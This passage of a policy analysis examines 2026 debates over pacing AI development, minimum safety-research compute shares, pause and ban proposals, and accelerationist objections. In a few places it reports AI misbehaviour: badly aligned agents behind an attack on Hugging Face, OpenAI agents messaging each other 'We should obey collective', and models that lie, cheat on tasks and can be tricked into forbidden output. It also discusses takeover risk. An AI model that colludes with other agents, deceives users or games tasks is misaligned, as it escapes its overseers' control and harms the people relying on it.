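The Institute for Progress made a more careful version of the investment argument in August 2026, in response to the July letter. It proposed that "pacing" should mean moving resources when a threshold is reached. If a developer's automated research became risky enough, the government would encourage the developer to shift chips and staff into safety and society's defences, or into wider use of existing AI. The report's possible thresholds, offered only as illustrations, include an unusually fast jump in a model's reasoning scores, an AI system that can break widely used encryption, and an incident in which a model's misbehaviour causes a set amount of harm.

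The think tank says this "need not entail slowing innovation overall" because risky progress may not last, wider use of existing AI has "huge value", and frontier development could move much faster than it does today even if it were paced.

Gan's starting split of 50 percent of compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers can illustrate the claim about wider use. Suppose a developer crosses a threshold and moves half of its capability compute to customers. Customers then get 70 points of compute instead of 45, an increase of 56 percent. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so halving capability research delays later models by six months. Whether innovation as a whole slows depends on whether much heavier use of today's models is worth more than getting better models six months sooner. Developers already choose the balance that suits them,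 so moving them away from it makes them worse off. The public could still benefit, because part of what a developer earns by being first is taken from rivals, and much of the value of wider use goes to people other than the developer.

If the chips go to safety instead, customers get nothing extra and the later models still arrive six months late. Any gain then has to come from safety research that lets automated research continue when it would otherwise have had to stop. This is the investment argument again, and the same number is missing.

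The comparison with today is true but doesn't settle whether a rule counts as a slowdown. If automation would make AI progress four times faster and a rule held it to twice as fast, the rule's supporters would be right that the pace had doubled, and its opponents would be right that the rule had cut it in half. The question is also partly hypothetical. When the Institute for Progress wrote, Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had set a faster trend, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up.

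So the claim is defensible if "innovation" includes using AI as well as improving it, but wrong about the frontier. The think tank doesn't apply it to the frontier, where its plan is meant to slow some research. It also hedges its support for the plan. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary for the economics blog Noahpinion, Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote that they "aren't certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides", especially if governments regulate badly.

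The Institute for Progress's plan would move resources only after a threshold is crossed, so it costs almost nothing if automated research never speeds up dangerously. By contrast, a floor applies from the day it comes into force and costs the same whether or not the danger appears. The think tank comes closest to recommending a floor when it asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, to write guidelines that cover, among other things, the appropriate split between capability research and work on monitoring and controlling AI. It doesn't ask anyone to commit to following them.

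The simplest statement of the optimistic view comes from OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), who wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* on 9 September 2026 that "Safety does not stand in the way of progress". He argued that safety lets progress go further because people and governments won't adopt technology they don't trust. He was calling for mandatory national rules that depend on how capable a model is, and he did not mention a minimum safety share. He also wrote that if OpenAI can't meet certain safety standards without slowing capability growth, it should put the standards first, and he called for shared rules on when development should slow or stop. Together, these statements imply that safety and progress support each other in the long run but can conflict in the short term. OpenAI later admitted that its new requirements slow its releases, which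 fits that reading.

### Who wants a slowdown as well?

Several people who want more resources for safety also want slower AI, though they differ in how much slower. This table gives what each has put in writing:

| Who | On safety resources | On speed |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Hinton and colleagues | At least a third of AI research budgets | Governments should be ready to halt development if abilities become worrying |
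| AI Futures Project | A minimum that rises to 25 percent of compute | Wants to pace the frontier |
| ptd | 25 percent of compute, and more later | Wants the floor as a precedent for a pause |
| Grace Atwood, Anthropic | The industry should redirect effort towards safety research | Doesn't think this means a slower pace of research |
| Mowshowitz | Labs should move resources to safety | Opposed forcing a general slowdown before the Hugging Face attack; a small loss of capability is fine |
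| Institute for Progress | Move resources to safety or wider use after a threshold | Slow only the riskiest automated research |
| Amodei | Asks for no minimum share | Slower, without a pause |
| Micah Carroll, OpenAI | Names no share | An international slowdown or "indefinite ban" may soon be needed |

Bengio and Hinton are the clearest case because they made both requests in the same paper. Hinton has also put the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20 percent, according to The Business Times, and someone who believes that has good reason to want both the research and the power to stop. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team and complained that it was short of compute, now works at Anthropic and signed the July letter. His signature shows that he wants governments to be able to slow AI development, but not that he wants them to do it now.

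The letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, says that companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to control them, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could pace development across the whole frontier. It does not ask for a pause, or for any change of speed yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request as companies.

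akrolsmir counted 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous, with 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,324 when the programmer Willison described the letter. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate by Andrew Trask, based on LinkedIn staff counts, that signatories made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff. The list is heavy with chief scientists and company founders, so it says a good deal about the views of senior researchers and much less about everyone else's.

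Its signatories agree on little beyond the request itself, as their comments show and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also pointed out. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing will be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Dawn Song of Meta called pacing "heavy-handed" and said it may never be necessary. Hadfield doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, fears every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, warned that many proposals for a slowdown or pause would concentrate power in a few hands.

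Atwood came closest to describing a floor. She wrote that slowing down should mean that the industry deliberately redirects more of its effort into safety research, not that it does less research and development. By her definition, a floor is a slowdown, though it doesn't slow total research. It does slow capability research, unless developers find the extra safety resources somewhere else.

### Amodei's position

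Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that more safety spending is not enough. He wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that developers also have to improve AI's abilities more slowly, so that risk prevention has time to catch up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development since roughly the summer, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a group of badly aligned agents would do.

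He thought differently in 2023, when people proposed a pause. The models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, so he saw little use for the extra time, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says current models are capable enough to learn from. The same reasoning would apply to a floor. Spending a third of OpenAI's or Google's research budget on safety might have taught researchers little in 2023, when Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked for it, and might teach them a lot more now.

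Amodei does not want a pause. In his November essay he gave three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he thinks it is possible to build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause by everyone, including China. If China is Amodei's main objection, he might support such a pause once it became possible, but if the benefits and his confidence in safety are reason enough by themselves, he would oppose it even then.

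### What does a supporter's wish for a slowdown tell us?

A supporter's wish for a slowdown is not evidence of how much a given floor would slow AI. The same floor would cause the same delay whether Carroll or a chip industry lobbyist proposed it. To show that a floor is really a pause, a critic has to look at the percentage, what counts as safety, and where the chips would come from.

Supporters who want a slowdown will probably ask for a higher floor if the first one barely causes a slowdown. Two of the published proposals, from the AI Futures Project and ptd, already include increases, and each increase delays development more than the last. At fivefold growth, and if all the chips come from capability research, the AI Futures Project's rise from 5 to 25 percent delays development by 54 days. A rise from 25 to 50 percent adds 92 days, and one from 50 to 75 percent adds 157. An opponent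 could reasonably accept the first delay and worry about the third, and it would be fair to ask supporters where they would stop.

Anthropic's requests have grown in this way, although they concern pacing and testing. In June 2026 its policy was that governments should be able to intervene in the deployment of AI systems that pose significant risks. The September essay went further and argued for control over the industry's overall pace, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress leaked in October. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft "doesn't include everything we would ultimately like to see passed into law", partly because the pacing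 ideas were too new to turn into legal language. By the end of November, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Amodei wanted a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build its successor. He also wanted a law against training or deploying more capable systems unless their makers had met matching safety standards.

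The record fits a change of mind at least as well as a plan that Anthropic revealed in stages. Amodei dates his change of mind to recent events, and OpenAI's position has shifted too. Altman, whom Axios describes as a leading proponent of faster AI, said after the Hugging Face attack that "we may have to pace" development. Lehane acknowledged that the recent jump in what AI can do had led OpenAI to back some California bills it had previously declined to endorse. In either case, what Anthropic asks for now is a poor guide to what it will ask for next year.

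### Is the purpose still hidden?

Critics who call a safety rule a backdoor pause accuse its backers of wanting to slow or stop AI and of concealing it. By the autumn of 2026, the people running the leading companies were openly saying they wanted to slow AI, so the charge of concealment doesn't fit them. Amodei wrote "We must slow the pace" in bold type. Altman replied that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that he expects and hopes for voluntary slowdowns "to become commonplace" until the industry has shared safety standards.

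It is more convincing on how far they would go. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, complained that the July letter softened the danger. He thought readers would take its phrase about addressing "emerging risks" to mean incidents like the Hugging Face attack, while signatories meant AI that humans can no longer control. Mowshowitz, who admires the letter, agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and counted the choice of "pacing" over "pause" or "slowdown" among the clever moves that brought in so many signatures. Drafters of joint letters do this all the time, but a careful critic can still cite an admirer's own account of wording that left the signatories' fears unstated.

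Some observers suspect a commercial motive instead. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his September essay, and Alberto lists "marketing ploy" among the interpretations of it. Others suspect that developers will slow down less than they say. According to Outlook India, Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed the essay but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from public release. If he is right, the public would see a slowdown while developers continued at much the same speed in private.

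## Do pause advocates want floors, or regard them as a poor substitute?

The best-known groups campaigning to stop the development of superhuman AI, including PauseAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, propose bans, licences, limits on training and penalties for harm. None of their main proposals includes a minimum share of spending for safety research or argues against one, though one of the groups may have discussed the idea in a less prominent publication. Their proposals suggest that they would find a spending floor far too weak, but not necessarily worthless.

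### What do the four groups ask for?

PauseAI (2024) wants governments to halt the training of any AI stronger than GPT-4 until developers can make such systems safe and the public can control them democratically. An international agency would approve large training runs and hold regular meetings about the progress of safety research. PauseAI doesn't say who would pay for that research. It accepts that making such systems safe may be impossible, in which case it would never allow the training.

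MIRI's researchers have written the most detailed proposal for a halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty led by the United States and China to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many. Countries would also have to stop research into better training algorithms, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling threefold a year. A 90 percent safety floor would leave all of that research legal.

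ControlAI's American plan relies on a regulator. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* describes separate licences for training large models, running large data centres and building applications. Applicants for a training licence would have to submit plans for managing risks and shutting down dangerous systems. The regulator would also ban superintelligence and AI systems that improve other AI systems. Read literally, the second ban would prohibit some of the automated safety research that a compute floor might support. ControlAI's head, Miotti (2026), urged governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* to act without waiting for another warning shot.

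The Future of Life Institute comes closest to judging what companies put into safety. It publishes a scorecard of AI developers that covers support for safety research, among other things, according to The American Bazaar. In the July 2026 edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), no company scored above D+ on "existential safety", and six of the nine got an F. Reviewers gave some credit for work such as examining models' inner workings and monitoring their written reasoning, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), but existential safety was still the weakest category across the industry.

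The institute doesn't mention a budget in its demands of governments. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), its president's response to that week's speeches at the United Nations, welcomed calls for pacing and then listed four things he considered more practical: licences, liability, a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, and the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets.

| Group | What it would stop or license | What would have to happen first |
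|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Proof of safety, and democratic control |
| MIRI | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research that advances AI towards superintelligence | Years of success in alignment research, and agreement that the methods work |
| ControlAI | Unlicensed training above 10²⁵ operations; superintelligence altogether | A licence for the training; nothing for superintelligence |
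| Future of Life Institute | Unlicensed systems; recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI | A guarantee of control for a licence; nothing specified for the halt |

The demand for a floor has come mainly from scientists. Besides the paper by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* includes a call for leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Its signatories also want governments to fund academic and nonprofit safety research in at least the same proportion, and they want red lines that AI systems must not cross. Like Bengio and Hinton, they treat the floor as one part of a package, not as a replacement for the power to stop development.

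### Could more safety research still be inadequate?

The objection is based on how little developers understand the AI systems they make. They train a model instead of writing its goals by hand, and they can't fully explain why it behaves as it does or predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have failed at problems much easier than controlling a superintelligence: users can still trick models into producing forbidden output, and models cheat on tasks and lie despite developers' best efforts to prevent it. They expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake. They conclude that a halt is "the only acceptable mitigation" for the risk of AI taking over.

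A floor doesn't fit that conclusion because it regulates how much a company puts into safety research, whatever the results. A developer can meet a one-third floor in a day by reassigning chips, then train whatever it likes on the other two thirds. If the safety research fails, the rule doesn't require the training to stop. MIRI's limits would stay in place until the research had succeeded.

The delay formula gives a rough estimate of the effect a floor could have. Take a developer whose compute grows fivefold a year and whose safety share rises from 10 percent to one third. Its capability research falls 68 days behind. Its safety research gets 3.3 times as many chips, so it eventually reaches any given total of compute about 273 days sooner (ln 3.33 / ln 5 = 0.75 years). Together, these changes move safety forward about 11 months relative to capability, most of it within the first year.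 If compute only doubles each year, the gain is a little over two years. These estimates assume that safety research is short of chips, and the gain is smaller if it is short of ideas instead.

MIRI considers 11 months far too short. Scher and colleagues think a halt may have to last decades, and that even five years might not be enough. Someone who thinks developers will be only a few months short of solving alignment should expect the same floor to give them enough time. Whether the floor is adequate therefore depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows.

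There is also some disagreement about what to compare a floor with. Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, so they don't dismiss partial measures as useless. But they consider a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable. A floor that cut that chance to 8 percent would be an enormous gain over doing nothing, but it would still leave a risk that MIRI thinks no government should accept.

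Some pause advocates doubt that alignment would be enough even if it succeeded in time. The forum post *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* argues that one friendly AI would not necessarily stop unfriendly ones. A spending floor that covered only the leading companies would do little about a dangerous system built elsewhere.

But advocates of a halt also need safety research. MIRI would lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a long record of solving problems, and someone would have to pay for that work while no company could build a stronger model to sell. A spending floor could help during a halt if companies still had research budgets to take the money from.

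### Does safety work make it easier to carry on?

Critics call safety work, or talk about safety, "safetywashing" when it makes AI development look more responsible than it is. OpenAI's Superalignment pledge is a good candidate for the label, since the company was still advertising its Superalignment team two years after dissolving it.

A related charge applies even when the safety work is sincere. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), a Semafor article, quotes Liron Shapira, who responded to OpenAI's 2023 pledge by arguing that the company should pause. Shapira accepted that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried about alignment. He still called Anthropic "arguably the biggest offenders at tractability washing", which means making a problem look more solvable than it is, because "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody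 to build AI".

Shapira was talking about Anthropic and said nothing about floors, but the two charges have different implications for them. If companies fake their safety work, auditors can help, and a floor with good audits is better than a voluntary promise. But if real safety work reassures people who ought to be alarmed, audits make things worse, because a company could truthfully advertise that it had met the legal standard.

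Safety work may not reassure people. Much of what alarmed lawmakers in 2026 came from companies' own disclosures and from outside investigations of their systems. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, their release quoted messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another, including "We should obey collective", which investigators had uncovered after the attack on Hugging Face. Sanders and Casar were using the results of what people would count as safety research to argue for a ban.

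The usual reply to Shapira is that safety researchers need capable models to study. Amodei makes a version of this argument when he compares working without them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The plan to have AI systems do the alignment research, which was the purpose of OpenAI's Superalignment team, also requires capable models. On this view, a company that stopped building strong models could no longer learn how to make them safe.

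Scher and colleagues accept that the plan to automate alignment research might work if companies acted with much more caution than they do today. But they argue that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and that stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. The early systems would also have to be either already aligned or safe to use despite being misaligned. MIRI thinks both are unlikely, and doubts that anyone could be justifiably confident of either.

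The reply is weaker now than it was in 2023, because Amodei himself now considers models capable enough to learn from. MIRI's treaty would leave people free to use existing AI, so during a halt researchers could still study current models, but not the problems that appear only in stronger systems. Developers and MIRI both think such problems exist. Developers conclude that they should build those systems carefully, while MIRI concludes that nobody should build them until researchers know more.

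Some people in AI safety hold a position between the two. Rob Miles, the YouTuber Shapira was debating, thought that Anthropic was well placed to work on safety but that "it would be better if none of us were progressing towards" superintelligence.

### Do advocates see modest rules as a first step?

Several pause advocates publicly say they want floors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They propose to begin with less demanding measures, namely transparency and building confidence between countries, and to take more substantial steps as support grows. They note that arms control agreements have historically come about in stages.

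The forum post on a conditional treaty starts from a similar judgement, that many people don't regard a global pause as "politically palatable", and proposes a conditional agreement instead. Among supporters of floors, the clearest case is ptd, who wants a floor as a precedent for a pause.

PauseAI's proposal has a section headed "Other measures that effectively slow down", which includes a ban on training AI on copyrighted material and liability for developers when people commit crimes with their systems, but not spending floors. PauseAI writes that the copyright rule would help with copyright and inequality and would also slow progress towards superintelligence. This is close to what critics mean by a backdoor pause, except that PauseAI published its motive. Such statements are real evidence that some supporters of an ordinary-looking rule want it partly for the delay, but poor evidence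 about the motives of other supporters, such as an author who wants to be paid for her books.

A floor could make a later pause easier to enforce. MIRI's treaty depends on inspectors who can tell whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. A compute floor needs auditors who can tell safety research from capability research, which is harder. After a few years of enforcing a floor, a government would already have people with access to data centres, and companies would be used to reporting what their chips do. This would help pause advocates, and a company that fears a pause could reasonably object to the inspectors for that reason.

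A floor might instead use up the political will for stronger rules by letting lawmakers say they had dealt with the problem. None of the groups offers evidence about which effect would be larger. Arms control agreements are an imperfect precedent because they limited the weapons themselves, while a floor limits only how a company divides its budget.

### When is a safety condition also a ban?

Advocates can also win support by describing a strict rule in milder terms. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the prohibition would stay in place until most scientists agreed that developers could build such a system safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it.

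The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. BetaKit lists Prince Harry, the musician Grimes, and the right-wing commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. About a month later, when the statement had more than 120,000 signatories, the Future of Life Institute described it as "calling for a ban".

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, also signed it, but he wrote that it was a "proposal to require adequate safety measures" rather than "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

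A rule that forbids X until Y is a condition, but it is also a ban for anyone who can't achieve Y. If a law forbids selling a medicine until trials show that it is safe, a company with good trial results only has to file some paperwork, but a company that doesn't know how to run the trial can't sell the medicine at all. Similarly, if nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe, requiring proof of safety stops everyone who is trying to build one.

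Russell's description has support in the statement's text, because the prohibition could end and covers only superintelligence, so developers could carry on with other AI. But it leaves out the political condition of public buy-in, under which a system that every scientist considered safe would remain illegal if the public didn't want it. The signatories also didn't say how to measure scientific consensus, and a developer facing a group of determined sceptics might never get it.

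The condition's strictness also depends on the reader's view of the science. Bengio wrote beside his signature that to advance safely towards superintelligence, scientists must work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". An optimist about that research would expect the prohibition to be temporary. PauseAI's proposed pause is conditional in the same way, and the group explicitly states the pessimistic case, in which researchers never solve the problem and the pause never ends.

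A floor works differently, because a company can always meet it by moving resources, without waiting for a scientific discovery. No floor below 100 percent forbids capability research outright. Critics who think a safety rule is a disguised ban would therefore have a better case against a rule that requires proof of safety than against a floor, at least at the levels proposed so far. But a floor that counted only research shown to have made systems safer could have the same effect as a proof requirement, since a company might be unable to comply however much it spent.

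### What does an open ban look like?

On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, which made Sanders the first prominent American politician to call for one, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They unveiled the bill on 23 September. "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down,'" Sanders told the Associated Press, whose story the Los Angeles Times ran as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

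The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI. The ban has no condition that would lift it, which makes it stricter in form than MIRI's treaty. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has safety rules and a process for reviewing models, so the government could end it by completing that work, whatever progress scientists had made. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is ten times MIRI's limit.

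*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a law under which violators could go to prison for up to 20 years and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The summary does not include a minimum share of spending for safety.

The sponsors justify the bill partly as a way to hold the companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes Meta and OpenAI as saying they would stop development if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely, and Anthropic as promising in 2023 to pause if its models outran its safeguards.

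The definitions may cause more trouble than the penalties. The summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The press release introducing the bill, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. The summary's wording could ban a system that was only as good as people. The bill also bans systems with precursors of superintelligence, including the ability to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Current models already lie to users, so that clause, read broadly, would cover systems in use today.

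Sanders, who rejects pacing, has explained why he would not settle for less: "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal. You hit the brakes." He would presumably think even less of a floor that slowed capability research by 68 days. Others who fear superintelligence disagree about tactics. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". He didn't say that approach should be a floor.

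The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, but Democrats won both chambers in November, according to Landes. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reported after his Senate speech of 2 December. President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, could still veto it. While the bill is before Congress, though, lawmakers who want to slow AI have a proposal with that aim in its title, and less need to pursue it through a spending rule.

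## Why do accelerationists and industry lobbyists suspect a hidden purpose?

Critics of AI safety rules make two accusations, which they often conflate. The first is that a rule's supporters secretly want to slow AI down. The second is that leading companies support a rule because it will hurt their rivals more than themselves. This is usually called regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to their own advantage.

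If minimum spending rules are a disguised slowdown, they should hurt the leading developers most, because those companies do most of the research that would be held back. We would then expect them to oppose the rules. We would expect them to ask for the rules if the hidden purpose is to put them further ahead of their rivals. US Vice President JD Vance made both charges in a speech in Paris in February 2025. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, he warned that heavy regulation might "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors.

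A rule could fit both charges, slowing AI and benefiting the leading companies, if it worked like a cartel, a group of companies that profit by agreeing not to compete. If AI developers agreed to improve their models more slowly, each could spend less on training without losing customers to the others. The leaders would gain as long as nobody outside the agreement caught up. So besides asking whether leading companies support a rule, a critic has to look separately at how fast the frontier moves and how far ahead the leaders are.

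None of the critics quoted below was talking about a safety research floor, so applying their arguments to one means extending them.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Both charges appear in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay in which Andreessen (2023), co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued against AI regulation. He borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who noticed that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal liquor when the legal sellers were closed.

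Andreessen's AI Baptists sincerely believe the technology is dangerous, and his bootleggers take advantage of their fear. SiliconANGLE (2023), which covered the essay in the context of that spring's calls for a pause, describes him as calling that fear a "moral panic". According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he wanted to let big companies and startups build AI as aggressively as they can, put no barriers in front of open-source AI, and stop big companies from using false claims of risk to set up a government-protected cartel. A month later he said on a podcast that big companies wanted that kind of protection, a barrier that would force anyone in the AI business to have "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people" (Fortune, 2023).

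The comparison to Baptists and bootleggers is useful because one law can have both kinds of supporter. But it is a theory about who supports a law, not whether the law is good. Sunday closing may have been wise or foolish regardless of what bootleggers earned from it. Andreessen questioned the Baptists' motives and complained that nobody could test their claims about danger. His own scheme is just as hard to test, because it counts a supporter with nothing to gain as a Baptist and one with something to gain as a bootlegger, so no supporter of a safety rule could be evidence against it.

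### Why would any delay be wrong?

The fullest statement of the accelerationist view is Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), which defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He argues that economic growth comes only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he concludes that lasting growth has to come from technology. He also argues that each advance speeds up the next, so a delay today means losing whatever people would have built on the missing advance.

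He thinks AI matters more than other technologies because it can help with almost any problem, including disease. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep only about 2 percent of the value their inventions create, so the public would bear nearly all the loss from a delay. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that it is "a form of murder" when people die because an AI that could have saved them was stopped from existing.

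Supporters of floors seldom calculate how many deaths the delay could cause. Roughly 60 million people die each year. In the standard example, a one-third floor delays more capable AI by 68 days. If that AI will eventually prevent 1 percent of deaths, the delay leads to about 110,000 additional deaths. If it will prevent half of all deaths, the delay leads to more than 5 million.

Andreessen doesn't weigh those deaths against the lives a rule might save. About 8 billion people are alive now. On the 1 percent assumption, the floor saves as many lives, on average, as are lost to the delay if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by about one in 70,000. On the 50 percent assumption, it has to lower the chance by about one in 1,400. Someone who shares Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent risk would expect safety research to lower the risk by far more than either amount. Andreessen wouldn't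 accept the comparison, because he thinks software decides to murder the human race only in movies. He and supporters of a floor therefore disagree almost entirely about the size of the danger, and the length of the delay hardly affects the comparison.

His word "any" also weakens the argument. Taken literally, his objection applies to a spending floor of 1 percent as well as to a moratorium. It even applies to the safety research that developers already choose to do, unless that research improves their models enough to make up for the spending. A floor below the share a developer already spends on safety causes no deceleration.

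### From diverted chips to a disguised pause

An accelerationist could give three reasons for calling a spending minimum a hidden pause. Chips reserved for safety experiments cannot train better models, so the rule slows progress from the first day. The required percentage can rise later, and some of the rule's supporters want it to. Someone also has to define safety research, so an official could tighten the rule by narrowing that definition, without changing the percentage.

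The third step resembles a complaint that Andreessen's firm has already made about another kind of rule. In *The Precautionary Empire*, an essay on the firm's website, McCune (2025) attacked SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that had failed the year before. He wrote that it demanded audits that were almost impossible to pass and that "functioned as a backdoor to hobble progress". He also called many of the more than 1,000 AI bills then before state and federal lawmakers "barriers disguised as common sense regulation". His point was that a regulator who sets a condition nobody can meet has in effect banned the activity.

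A developer can always meet a floor by moving chips, so a floor could work this way only through its definition of safety. Suppose the invented company that Dean and Larsen use to illustrate their disclosure format faces a 25 percent floor and its compute grows fivefold a year. If the rule counts automatic misuse monitors as safety, and adds them to the research total, the company has to move 10 percentage points of compute out of capability research, which delays it by about 39 days. If the rule counts only research that does little for capability, the company has to move 13 points and loses about 51 days. An official who switched from the looser definition to the stricter one would add 12 days of delay while the floor stayed at 25 percent.

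Diversion is certain but modest at the levels people have proposed. Raising the percentage would divert much more, and everyone would see it happen. Congress would have to vote to raise a percentage written into law, but an agency with the power to set it could raise it with much less attention. The published plans of the AI Futures Project and ptd both include increases, so the step in the argument about raising the percentage has the best evidence.

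McCune also thinks regulation should focus on how people use AI, not on how companies develop it. A spending floor regulates only development, so he would presumably oppose one even if he trusted everyone who proposed it.

### Did Anthropic revive the pause?

In June 2026 the Internet Governance Project, a research group that Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech co-founded, wrote that Anthropic had "resurfaced the call for a pause" from 2023, with more rational-sounding arguments but the same fear. Anthropic had just published its essay on AI systems that help to build their successors. The group noted that three years after the 2023 letter "humans are still around" and American unemployment was only 4.3 percent.

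Anthropic's wording was milder than that. It wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced systems, which is different from asking anyone to do so, and it promised research on the tools that a credible slowdown would need. But Anthropic itself used the word "pause", so the group wasn't reading a secret meaning into the text.

The group mainly doubts that a pause could work, because every government and every company in the computer industry would have to take part, and each would gain by cheating while the others held back. Few would open their best hardware and software to foreign inspectors, and nobody could force a large state to comply. The group argues that a pause that did work would require "systematic surveillance and control" of computing around the world. It also worries that talk of catastrophic risk encourages the US government to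 treat AI as a weapon, as officials did with encryption in the 1970s. Two days before Anthropic's essay, an executive order had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government confidential access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release.

Some of these objections apply to a floor more than others. One government could impose a floor on a few domestic companies without a treaty, so the difficulty of getting rival states to agree matters less unless the floor is international. The worry about surveillance is stronger, because an inspector checking a compute floor would have to read a company's research plans to learn what each experiment is for. For someone who cares about limits on state power, this intrusion is a better reason to oppose a compute floor than any theory about its supporters' motives.

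Since June, Anthropic has moved towards slowing down and away from pausing. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing," according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a blog post that collects hostile reactions to the November essay. Someone who believes that every slowdown causes deaths has no reason to be reassured by this distinction.

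### Who gains when leaders ask for rules?

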